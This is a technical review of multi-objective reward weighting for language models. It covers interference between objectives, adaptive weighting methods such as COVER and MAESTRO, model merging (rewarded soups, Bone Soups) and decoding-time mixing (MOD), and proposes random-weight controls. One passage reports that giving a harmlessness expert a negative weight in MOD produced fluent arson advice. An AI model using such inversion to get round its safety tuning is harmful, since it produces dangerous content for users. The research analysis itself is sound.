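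The main test again used MATH-500 with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of all earlier training responses, so the standard gets stricter as the model's answers shrink. With equal weights, the average response from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base shrank from 989 tokens to 113. Accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36. When accuracy was the only reward, it ended at 0.535, so most of the drop came from the other two rewards.

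Lu and Jiang call this *cross-objective interference*. They count a run as interfering if one objective improves while another falls from its peak by more than both the noise level and 15% of its range. They tested ten methods on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, every method except COVER and PAMA lost accuracy as another objective improved, and PAMA failed to learn the task at all. Accuracy under MGDA fell 0.42 from its peak, three times the drop under equal weights, so an adaptive rule can do considerable harm.

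On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. PAMA again failed to learn, and accuracy with equal fixed weights fell 0.20 from its peak. That drop is the study's most striking result against fixed weights, but it comes from a single run. When Lu and Jiang repeated the test with GRPO, equal weights no longer caused interference on this model and matched COVER at 0.62.

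### The covariance law

To explain how an objective can fall while the total rises, Lu and Jiang analyse one small update. It multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η s(y)), where s is the weighted sum of rewards and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For small η, the average reward on objective m changes by approximately

η × Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective therefore improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it.

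Their example has only two possible responses, one good and one bad for objective m. If p is the probability of the bad one, then

Cov(r_m, s) = p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad)

Suppose the good response is correct but long and disorganized, and the bad one is wrong but short and clear. With equal weights, the good response totals 1/3 and the bad one 2/3. If p is 0.5, the covariance for accuracy is 0.25 × 1 × (−1/3), or −0.083. An update with η = 1 lowers accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.417. Each further update raises log(p/(1 − p)) by 1/3, and after ten updates accuracy is about 0.03. With an accuracy weight above 0.5, accuracy would rise instead.

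The law covers only one step at a time, and the sign of the covariance did not reliably predict declines. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts and declined. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts but still fell well below its peak.

### COVER and its accuracy gain

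COVER (Covariance-floor Enforced Reweighting) raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target c*_m, even if the covariance is still positive:

c̄_m ← (1 − τ) c̄_m + τ c_m

λ_m ← λ_m × exp(η_λ × max(0, c*_m − c̄_m))

Here λ_m is the weight on objective m before rescaling. For each batch, c_m measures how strongly reward m varies with the clipped advantage weight, which is how strongly the update pushes each response after clipping. The first line smooths this noisy measurement, with τ = 0.1, and η_λ = 0.05 sets how quickly λ_m grows. λ_m can never fall, and the weights stop changing if every objective reaches its target.

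On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER ended at an accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for equal fixed weights, both averaged over three seeds. COVER's result required a target of 0.40, the largest of six that Lu and Jiang tried. With the default target of 0.15, it ended at 0.351, no better than fixed weights. At 0.40, accuracy's share of the total weight rose from 33% to 74%, while responses averaged 189 tokens instead of 116 and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects the declining objective by sacrificing conciseness and does not improve the trade-off as a whole.

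The covariance measurement probably contributed little to this gain. The smoothed covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached 0.40. In that range, the formula raises the weight by 1.2% to 1.8% per update. A preset increase of 1.5% per update would give almost the same weights without measuring covariance. A fixed accuracy weight of 0.5 or 0.6 might also have worked, since training on accuracy alone reached 0.535.

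When the objectives already improved together, COVER did little harm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its accuracy was 0.830, compared with 0.848 for equal weights, but its answers were more concise. On short programming tasks, it ended with a higher pass rate than equal weights (0.475 compared with 0.424) and less concise answers. On a summarization task, coverage of the source collapsed with or without COVER. With a 7-billion-parameter model, only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the drop and ended above equal weights, so COVER requires tuning a target instead of tuning weights.

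### Controls for the timing of the weights

None of the nine algorithms sets weights at random, so a win over equal weights could come from variation in the weights alone. It could also come from a better average balance between the rewards. Each control below starts from a completed adaptive run and removes part of what the adaptive rule did.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
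| Fixed weights at the run's time average | The average balance | All variation |
| Weights redrawn at every step around that average | The average balance and some variation | The rule's values and their timing |
| The run's own weights in shuffled order | The average balance and every value used | The timing |

For the time-average baseline, the developer rescales the weights at each step to sum to one, averages them over all steps, and trains a new model with those averages as fixed weights. If the new model matches the adaptive run, the adaptive rule has only found good fixed weights. The rule is still useful if finding those weights by search would take more training runs.

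Randomly redrawn weights need to have the same averages as the adaptive run's weights. Random loss weighting gives every objective the same average weight, so it would be a weak baseline for a run that moved most of the weight to accuracy. A Dirichlet distribution can match the run's averages. For average weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its parameters can be 6, 2 and 2, and multiplying all three by the same number changes only the spread.

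GRPO complicates this control because its normalization depends on the weights. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, each reward enters the advantage with a coefficient of 0.71. If the program puts all the weight on one randomly chosen reward, each reward's coefficient averages only 0.5. The random run then gets a weaker push towards both objectives, so the developer should try several learning rates for each method.

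The shuffled sequence is the most direct test of timing. The developer records the weights at every step, puts them in random order and trains again from the same starting model, preferably with several different orders. But shuffling also makes a smooth schedule erratic. COVER's accuracy weight rose steadily from 33% to 74%, and a shuffled version would jump around within that range. Shuffling blocks of perhaps 20 steps would keep the schedule smoother. The developer can also replay the weights in their original order with a new random seed. If the replay does as well as the adaptive run, a preset schedule is enough, and the weights don't need to respond to the model's progress.

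### Papers that ran part of the test

Lu and Jiang ran the time-average control on IFEval, where COVER's weights had barely changed. All results in the table are averages over three seeds. Helpfulness here measures only length, up to 150 words.

| Weights on helpfulness, constraints and conciseness | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
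| Fixed at COVER's average (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| Fixed at (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

COVER scored higher on constraint following than the average weights did, 0.714 to 0.676, and Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that timing matters. The evidence is weak, because the average weights gave higher helpfulness and neither policy dominates the other. The fixed weighting in the third row is a bigger challenge because its three scores average 0.854, compared with 0.778 for COVER, so a user who valued the objectives equally would prefer it. The time-average control would be more informative on MATH-500 with a target of 0.40, where COVER changed the weights substantially and raised accuracy.

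*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a policy that takes reward weights as an input. The policy learns from its own best responses, while a second network learns which weights to give it for each prompt. In one variant, a simple rule that derives the weights from the reward models' scores replaced the second network. This rule did worse than random weight vectors. Because the policy is given the weights and learns by imitation, the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning with weights the policy can't see.

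*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shuffled control in a related problem, how to mix credit for a whole episode with credit for individual steps. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulator and adjusts the mixture using a score for how critical each step is. The model succeeded on 96.9% of tasks with this rule and on 88.5% when the researchers randomly reassigned the scores among the steps. A fixed half-and-half mixture, the best of five they tried, reached 93.1%. The assignment of scores to steps evidently mattered, but varying the mixture randomly did worse than keeping it fixed at half and half. The rule's gain over the shuffled run was 8.4 percentage points, more than twice its 3.8-point gain over the best fixed mixture, so a comparison with the shuffled run alone would have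 overstated its benefit.

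## Testing merged models and decoding-time mixtures

Adaptive weighting still produces only one compromise between the rewards per training run. A developer can instead train one model per reward and combine the models using any weight vector. Trying another combination takes evaluation but no further training. This makes random search a much stronger baseline, because a developer with enough compute for only a few training runs can still try hundreds of combinations.

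### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune a separate copy of one pretrained model on each reward, then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_dθ_d

Here θ_i denotes the parameters of the expert trained on reward i, and the merging coefficients λ_i are non-negative and sum to one. The result is a single model that runs as fast as any one expert.

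A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so averaging the experts' parameters could easily produce a model that outputs nonsense. Rame and colleagues rely on *linear mode connectivity*, the assumption that on every reward the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the experts' scores. They attribute this to the shared starting point, which keeps the fine-tuned copies close together. The assumption fails for networks trained from scratch. It still held when they doubled the number of fine-tuning epochs on the two tasks they checked.

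Soups would be of little use if connectivity were their only property. Suppose two experts score (9, 2) and (2, 9). Choosing between them by a fair coin flip for each response gives an average of (5.5, 5.5), which is all that connectivity implies for the equal mixture. No user whose utility is a weighted sum of the two scores would prefer that average to the better expert under their weights. A useful soup therefore has to score well above the line between its experts. The coin flip is a random baseline for checking this, and it needs no extra training. Rame and colleagues make the stronger assumption that soups cover the Pareto front.

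They prove that this approximately holds for quadratic rewards whose directions of curvature coincide. The simplest case shows why. Suppose each reward falls with the squared distance from its expert's parameters:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − a_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives a maximum at the average of the experts with coefficients

λ_i = w_i a_i / (w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d)

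So the best policy is a soup, but its coefficients equal the reward weights only if all the curvatures a_i are the same. If a reward is steeper along some parameters than others, the ideal coefficients differ between parameters, so no single set is exactly right for all of them.

The original language-model tests used LLaMA-7B, from early 2023. On two summarization tasks, Rame and colleagues compared soups of two experts with separate models trained on different weightings. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, soups scored 0.367 and the separate models 0.340; on Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The soups thus came close to the separate models' front with two training runs instead of many.

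They also ran what amounts to a random-weight baseline, computing the expected utility of M separately trained models, averaged over every way of picking M weightings from 11 evenly spaced ones. Matching a soup of two experts took far more than two such models. But a soup always contains both corners, the weightings that put all the weight on one objective, and only one of the 55 possible pairs does. As with PALM, some of the soup's lead probably comes from the corners.

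### Experts trained on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that experts trained on single rewards are often the wrong ingredients. They illustrate this with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal reward weights, the best policy is at (2, −0.6), but the equal-weight soup is at (2, 0), because averaging doesn't account for how steeply r₂ falls along y.

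Bone Soups trains each expert on a mixture that gives its main reward a weight of β and splits the rest evenly among the others. With two rewards and β = 0.7, the experts train on 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂. The program then looks for merging coefficients that reproduce the user's weights w:

0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ = w₁

0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ = w₂

The solution is λ₁ = (w₁ − 0.3)/0.4 and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁. For weights of (0.6, 0.4), the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. For (1, 0), they are 1.75 and −0.75, so the merged model lies beyond the first expert, on the side away from the second.

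In the two-parameter example, the new experts are at about (1.6, −0.26) and (2.4, −0.81), and their equal average is (2, −0.53). The table shows how far each approach falls short of the best possible weighted sum.

| Weight on the second reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup, coefficients equal to the weights | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Rewarded soup, best possible coefficients | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0 |
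| Bone Soups, β = 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.18 |

Bone Soups is almost perfect in the middle and worse at the corners, where it has to extrapolate. In the second row, better coefficients remove 71% of the ordinary soup's loss at equal weights without any change to the experts, which matters for the choice of baseline.

In a question-answering task, Xie and colleagues found that extrapolated Bone Soups models beat single-reward experts on the experts' own rewards. They suggest that mixed rewards make training more stable. When they trained on factuality alone, the policy drifted quickly from its starting point and they had to stop training early.

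On that task, Bone Soups had hypervolumes of 0.35, 0.86 and 0.20 for three pairs of objectives, compared with 0.28, 0.82 and 0.17 for rewarded soups. Both also beat separately trained models, but those contributed only two or three points to each front, compared with nine or more for the merged models. With LLaMA-2 7B, Bone Soups had a hypervolume of 1.24 on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups.

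Lee and colleagues reran rewarded soups and Bone Soups with five seeds while testing their own steerable policy, MAESTRO. With β = 0.7, Bone Soups had 8% more hypervolume than rewarded soups on harmlessness and helpfulness, 26% more on humour and helpfulness, and 59% more on summarization. It also had a higher inner product on all three. For harmlessness and helpfulness, training took 18.5 GPU hours for the two rewarded-soup experts, at least 18.8 for the Bone Soups experts, and 102 for eleven separately trained models.

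The choice of β is less settled. Xie and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.6 on two of the three question-answering pairs, but Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at that value on a chat-assistant task. The merging formula may explain the collapse. At β = 0.6, a user who wants only the first reward gets coefficients of 3 and −2. If the two experts have independent training errors of equal size, merging multiplies that error by about 3.6, compared with 1.9 at β = 0.7 and 1.4 at β = 0.8.

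### Mixing predictions instead of parameters

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that, for common drift penalties, there are cases where no average of the experts' parameters is optimal. They also point out that an attention layer multiplies two sets of parameters, called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change the result. Suppose one model has the values 2 and 3 and another has −2 and −3. Both produce 6, but their averaged parameters are 0 and 0, which produce 0. This example shows that merging can fail, but not that it often does, because fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs like this.

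Their alternative, multi-objective decoding (MOD), keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions for each next token. Suppose training maximizes reward minus c times the divergence from the starting model π₀. The best policy for reward R_i then has probabilities proportional to π₀ exp(R_i/c). Raising each expert's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

π₁^w₁ × … × π_d^w_d ∝ π₀ exp((w₁R₁ + … + w_dR_d)/c)

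because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward, so the coefficients should equal the weights. This is exact for whole responses. MOD applies the product token by token and takes the highest-scoring token, which is an approximation.

For example, suppose a helpful expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while a harmless expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the products are √0.08 and √0.18, which normalize to 0.4 and 0.6, so the reply opens with "Sorry". The reply opens with "Sure" once the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.61.

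With three equally weighted objectives on a chat-assistant task, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than a rewarded soup's. MOD also generally beat soups on pairs of objectives, though separately trained models did better on harmlessness and humour. MOD accepts negative weights too. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, it gave fluent advice on arson, while the soup repeated a single word. Anyone who has a harmlessness expert can therefore give it a negative weight to produce harmful text.

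MOD can combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, using three weightings that they set at random from a coarse grid. The results show how much the weights matter:

| Weights (coding model, safety-tuned chat model, general chat model) | Maths score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
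| Coding model alone | 33 | 41.7 |
| General chat model alone | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 48.5 | 22.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 49 | 35.4 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 44 | 45.1 |

The nearly equal mixture did worse at coding than any of the three models in it. Shi and colleagues highlight the last mixture's gains of 7.9% to 33.3% over the coding model on three benchmarks. But that mixture runs 33 billion parameters for every token, compared with 7 billion for the coding model, and the general chat model alone is better at maths.

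### Adapters and routers

Running every expert for every token is slow. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compresses each expert into a small LoRA adapter for a shared base model. It merges some experts into extra adapters for mixed preferences, such as equal weights on three objectives. It also trains routers, small layers that decide how much of each adapter to use, depending on the text. Each router has its own weight vector and is trained with a smoothed Tchebycheff scalarization, which can reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front. For a new user, the method blends the adapters and routers whose weight vectors are closest to the user's preferences.

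Li and colleagues compared training and response times for three objectives with LLaMA-2 7B. They report training time in hours on four A100 GPUs and response time relative to that of a single model.

| Method | Models to store | Parameters stored, using adapters | Training time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for five weight vectors | One per weight vector | 7.80 billion | 210 hours | 1.0 |
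| Rewarded soup | One per objective | 7.48 billion | 126 hours | 1.0 |
| MOD | One per objective | 7.48 billion | 126 hours | 3.1 |
| Hierarchical experts | One | 7.64 billion | 132 hours | 1.2 |

Storing one model is no longer an advantage when every method uses adapters. Li and colleagues call their method predominantly training-free, but this is true only if someone has already trained the single-objective models, which takes 126 of the 132 hours.

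With five equally weighted objectives on HelpSteer, hierarchical experts averaged 62.1, compared with 60.0 for MOD and 58.2 for a rewarded soup. They also ranked first in 11 of 14 comparisons on two datasets that no method had trained on, but six of those wins involve a single objective, so they do not test mixing. With mixed preferences, hierarchical experts won five of eight comparisons. On helpfulness and harmlessness in HelpSteer2, they scored 0.66, below the rewarded soup (0.74) and MOD (0.77).

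### Random merging coefficients as a control

Soups and MOD need a rule that turns a user's weights into coefficients. Rewarded soups and MOD usually use the weights themselves as coefficients, while Bone Soups solves for the coefficients. The natural control keeps the same experts and draws the coefficients at random. Because each draw requires evaluation but no further training, the developer can try a hundred draws and keep the best.

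The developer generates responses to a set of validation prompts once for each draw and records the reward vector. Any user's weighted sum can then be computed from the same recorded rewards, so the number of responses to generate does not grow with the number of users. PALM benefited from the same reuse when it searched over MOD mixtures. Each MOD draw with three experts takes about three times as long as a draw with a soup.

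This control is a harder test for the rule than a random baseline is for training runs. With enough draws and no noise, the best draw cannot do noticeably worse than the rule, because both come from the same family of merged models. The rule therefore succeeds if it matches the best of many draws without the search. Skipping the search helps when a user wants an answer immediately, or when the developer has the expert models but not the reward models needed to score each draw.

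In the two-parameter example, random coefficients often beat a rewarded soup but rarely beat Bone Soups. At equal weights, a rewarded soup that uses the preference weights as its merging coefficients loses 0.90. A uniformly random coefficient on the second expert does better whenever it falls between 0.5 and 0.93, so one draw beats the rule 43% of the time, and the best of three beats it 81% of the time. For Bone Soups, a first coefficient drawn uniformly from −0.75 to 1.75, the range its formula uses, has only a 5% chance of improving on the rule, and even the best coefficient gains less than 0.006.

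The range of the draws matters because ordinary Dirichlet draws never produce a negative coefficient. With β = 0.7, they could reproduce only reward weights between 0.3 and 0.7, and Bone Soups would beat them at the ends of the front for that reason alone. Xie and colleagues ran an ablation with this defect. They kept their mixed-reward experts but used the user's weights as coefficients, so a user who wanted weights of (0.9, 0.1) would get a mixture equivalent to (0.66, 0.34). This version did worse than a rewarded soup on the factuality and completeness pair and slightly better on the other two pairs. The result shows that the coefficients have to match the experts, but not that the formula finds the best coefficients.

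As with steerable policies, if the evaluator sweeps the coefficients over their full range, every rule produces the same front of merged models, so a poor rule does not lower the hypervolume. The fairest measure is the difference between the inner product under the rule and the expected utility of the random draws, which is how much users lose by relying on the rule.

In the original rewarded soups method, Rame and colleagues sample merging coefficients uniformly at random and keep those that perform best on validation data. In an image-captioning test, setting the coefficients equal to the reward weights and choosing them by validation both came close to the optimum. Xie and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all use rewarded soups as a baseline with coefficients equal to the reward weights. This is convenient, but it omits the search, which could have found better coefficients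 for rewards with unequal curvature. None of the three groups reports whether their own rule beats the best of many random coefficients.

### Leaks in the selection

Reporting the same score used to select a model overstates its quality more when the search is larger. If 100 merged models are equally good and each validation score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will exceed that model's true score by about 0.125 on average, so the developer again needs fresh prompts for the final score. Shi and colleagues tried only three weightings for their mixture of coding and chat models, so the effect there is smaller, but they highlight the best of the three on the same benchmarks they used to pick it.

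Bone Soups has a different problem. After merging, it pushes the model further from its starting parameters θ₀:

θ′ = θ + α(θ − θ₀)

Xie and colleagues use validation data to choose α from five values between 0.1 and 0.5. Lee and colleagues report that the released code tunes this step on a validation set that overlaps the training set, and they left the step out of their own comparison.

Overlap with the training set does not reveal the test answers, so it need not inflate the test scores. It could even hurt Bone Soups by favouring an α that works only on familiar prompts. Unequal tuning is a more serious concern, because the same extrapolation would work on a rewarded soup. A method may also earn more reward simply by moving further from the starting model. The lead that Lee and colleagues measured without extrapolation is therefore better evidence for the mixed-reward experts than the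 original scores are.

### Random weights for the experts

The weights used to train the experts are a separate choice, and comparing them with random weights requires additional training runs. Xie and colleagues did this for three objectives, comparing their symmetric rule with eight "randomly constructed" sets of expert weights and ranking twelve methods on each pair of objectives.

| Expert weights | Average rank (1 is best) |
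|---|---|
| Symmetric, β chosen by short trial runs | 3.67 |
| Symmetric, β = 0.7 | 4.00 |
| Best of the eight random sets | 4.00 |
| Average of the eight random sets | 6.4 |
| Symmetric, β = 0.8 | 6.67 |
| Single rewards (rewarded soup) | 12.00 |

Every random set beat the rewarded soup on every pair, so training on mixed rewards helped no matter how Xie and colleagues chose the mixture. The evidence for the symmetric rule is much weaker, because one random set tied with β = 0.7 and the average random set did slightly better than β = 0.8. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are.

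The weights in the eight random sets varied only within a narrow range. Each expert's main reward had a weight of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and the other two rewards shared the rest equally. The test therefore measures whether the experts need the same β, and they don't seem to. It doesn't measure how experts with quite different weights would perform.

However, fully independent draws would be too weak a control. With two objectives, two uniform draws have a 19% chance of falling within 0.1 of each other. The experts would then be nearly identical, and the formula would need a coefficient with an absolute value of at least 5 at one end of the front, with a matching increase in error. A fair control would redraw pairs that are too close and keep the same merging formula.

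A baseline should also get the same budget for trial runs. Xie and colleagues train the experts for 20% of the full number of steps at each of three values of β, then keep the best value. For two objectives, this adds 1.2 full runs to the two that the experts need. A random control could use the same amount for short trials of three random pairs. A rewarded soup could use it to train a third expert with equal weights, where the two-parameter example shows the largest loss.

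The same question applies to where hierarchical experts place their extra adapters and routers. Li and colleagues chose regular positions by hand. On one dataset, adding a router for weights of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to four adapters lowered the score at equal weights from 1.06 to 1.03, while three routers at other positions raised it to 1.15. Some of that gain comes from having more routers, so three routers at random positions would be the right comparison. Each router takes a few hours to train and a merged adapter needs no training, so a developer could repeat this test with several random placements.

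## Testing policies steered by a stated preference

A merged model handles intermediate preferences only by combining experts after training. A steerable policy takes the weight vector as an input and trains on intermediate preferences directly, so one model can serve all users. Most such methods already draw their training weights at random, so the test is whether a rule for choosing those weights does better than a fixed random distribution.

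### Four ways to supply the weights

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target rewards in the prompt and needs only supervised fine-tuning. Each training prompt includes the scores that reward models gave to a response, and the model learns to produce that response. When the model is in use, a formula translates the user's weights into target scores, so the developer has to know each reward's range. RiC used about 10% of the GPU hours of a reinforcement learning baseline. It draws no weights during training, because the targets come from the scored responses.

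Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, build the weights into the parameters. They add a trainable correction to each of the model's parameter matrices:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s(w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + w_d a_d b_dᵀ)

W₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen. Training learns the vectors, and each product of two vectors is a pattern of changes to W₀. The k patterns with σ coefficients apply to every user (k is 8 in the experiments). The brackets contain one pattern per objective, applied in proportion to the user's weight for that objective. The factor s matters because the σ values mostly lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, far below typical weights. When Zhong and colleagues fixed s in advance instead of learning it for each matrix, the fronts became much worse.

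At each training step, Panacea draws a random weight vector, inserts it into every matrix and improves the weighted sum of the objectives. Zhong and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole Pareto front. But the proof assumes that the model can reach the best policy for every weight vector, and whether it can is most of what a developer would want to know.

In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) also condition the parameters on the preference weights. Their method, CLP, keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them according to those weights, much like a model soup, except that the copies are trained together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the preference weights as entering through the attention layers.

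*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes MO-ODPO, which again puts the weights in the prompt. The model writes two responses, the program labels the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. Suppose response A scores (0.9, 0.2) and response B scores (0.4, 0.6). The program prefers A if the first objective's weight is above 0.44 and B if it is below, so the model learns to respond differently to different weights. If A scored higher on both objectives, the program would prefer it at every weight, and the model would learn nothing about steering from the pair.

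Gupta and colleagues report that MO-ODPO dominates existing methods on two benchmarks and steers very well. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this with LLaMA-2-7B and LoRA, where the fronts stayed collapsed even after more epochs. They suspect that the method needs a starting model whose responses already vary along both objectives. Because Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a larger model, Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setup rather than to the method.

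### When the choice of distribution can matter

Panacea, CLP and MO-ODPO all fix the distribution of their training weights in advance. In theory, the choice of distribution may not matter. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if one model can be optimal at every weight vector, it is also optimal under any distribution that gives every region some probability. The choice matters when capacity or training time is limited, because better responses at some preferences then mean worse responses at others.

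Suppose 10% of the draws fall in a difficult region. Policy A scores 8 outside the region and 3 inside it, while policy B scores 7 and 4. A has the higher average, 7.5 to 6.7, so training on the average favours A even though it does worse in the difficult region. Drawing from that region more than half the time would reverse the choice, but the developer doesn't know in advance which region is difficult.

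The best distribution seems to vary. Lee and colleagues report that the best Dirichlet concentration for MO-ODPO was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, and that changing it had opposite effects on the two. They also cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that prompt-conditioned policies are particularly sensitive to this choice.

### How MAESTRO moves the distribution

MAESTRO states the weights in the prompt, as described earlier, and replaces the fixed distribution with an *adversary*, an update rule that shifts the draws towards poorly served preferences. Its objective is

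max over θ of min over α of E_w∼Dir(α)[ w · r_θ(w) ]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the concentration parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and r_θ(w) for the average rewards when the policy receives w. The concentrations start at 1, so the first draws are uniform. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector for each of eight prompts and generate the responses.
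2. Replace each reward with a smoothed rank among the eight, and combine the ranks into a score R using that response's weights.
3. For each objective i, compute g_i, the average of (R − mean R) × (ln w_i − expected ln w_i).
4. Multiply α_i by exp(−η g_i), and keep the result between 0.001 and 100.
5. Draw new weights from the updated distribution for 64 prompts, and train the policy on them with PPO.

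If responses with a high weight on objective i score below average, g_i is negative and α_i rises, so later draws favour that objective. Suppose there are only two responses, one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a score of 0.4, and the other with weights (0.1, 0.9) and a score of 0.6. At concentration 1, the expected value of ln w_i is −1, so g₁ is about −0.11 and g₂ about 0.11. With η = 0.1, the concentrations become 1.011 and 0.989. Each update is small, but thousands of them can move the distribution a long way. If balanced weights score worst, both concentrations tend to rise and later draws cluster around equal weights.

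The rule targets low scores, even where no policy could score higher. In the four-policy example, an ideal steerable policy scores 9 at the corners and 7 at equal weights, so an adversary would keep favouring equal weights even after the policy could no longer improve there. Lee and colleagues do observe that returns are much lower near the centre than at the corners, and that the adversary concentrates on the interior. The shortfall from the best achievable score would be a better target, but nobody knows that score for a language model.

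A worst-case objective does not require steering either, since Policy 2 alone would match the ideal worst score. Capping the concentrations at 100 keeps the draws from collapsing onto a single weight vector, but draws at that cap still have a standard deviation of only 0.035 around equal weights, well inside the range where Policy 2 is best. PPO encourages steering because it rewards each response using the weights in that response's prompt, and the distribution of those weights starts out uniform.

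Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's update is a heuristic rather than an exact gradient of the objective, because the adversary uses ranks within a batch instead of the rewards themselves.

### MAESTRO against other methods

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. Hypervolumes are averages over five seeds, and GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

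| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 20.12 |
| One run for each of 11 preferences | not reported | not reported | 101.94 |

MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 12% on one pair and 27% on the other, and both leads are several times the standard deviation between seeds. On summarization, the two methods are tied at 1.48 and 1.47. The summary quality and faithfulness reward models rank responses almost independently, which leaves little trade-off to learn. They order two responses the same way 44% of the time, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. When Lee and colleagues swapped in another summary reward model, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point,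 and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. Before training, developers can use the starting model's responses to measure how often two reward models agree.

The saving in GPU hours comes from doing one training run instead of eleven, not from the adversary. The eleven separate runs averaged 9.3 hours each, so MAESTRO took about as long as one of them. Training the same policy with a fixed distribution would save slightly more, because it wouldn't need the adversary's extra responses.

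The lead in hypervolume also has several possible causes. RiC uses supervised learning, Panacea puts the user's weights in the model's parameters, and the soups never train on those exact weights. MAESTRO's prompt also describes each objective in words, and removing those descriptions reduced its coverage at the ends of the front. Rankings can also reverse between implementations. Zhong and colleagues reported a hypervolume of 915 for Panacea and 517 for rewarded soups on helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Lee and colleagues found rewarded soups ahead. Panacea led by only 0.322 to 0.319 when Zhong and colleagues instead trained the same starting model on labelled pairs and scored how accurately it ranked such pairs.

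### Three fixed distributions

To isolate the effect of preference selection, Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO's policy without the adversary, drawing weights from Dirichlet distributions with concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. They kept the prompt format, model and training algorithm the same. The comparison between methods lacks this random-weight baseline, so this experiment is much more informative about preference selection.

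MAESTRO matched or beat every fixed concentration on both pairs of objectives. The gap was modest on harmlessness and helpfulness, where concentration 5 did best of the three and covered as wide a range as MAESTRO, but with a somewhat worse trade-off throughout. The gap was large on humour and helpfulness, where concentration 5 did worst and its front collapsed. A concentration of 0.5, which favours the corners, recovered much of the front.

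Concentration 5 almost never produces lopsided weights, so the policy evidently extrapolated to lopsided requests on one pair but not the other. A developer who copied the best setting from harmlessness and helpfulness would have got poor results on humour, which is the best argument for adapting the distribution.

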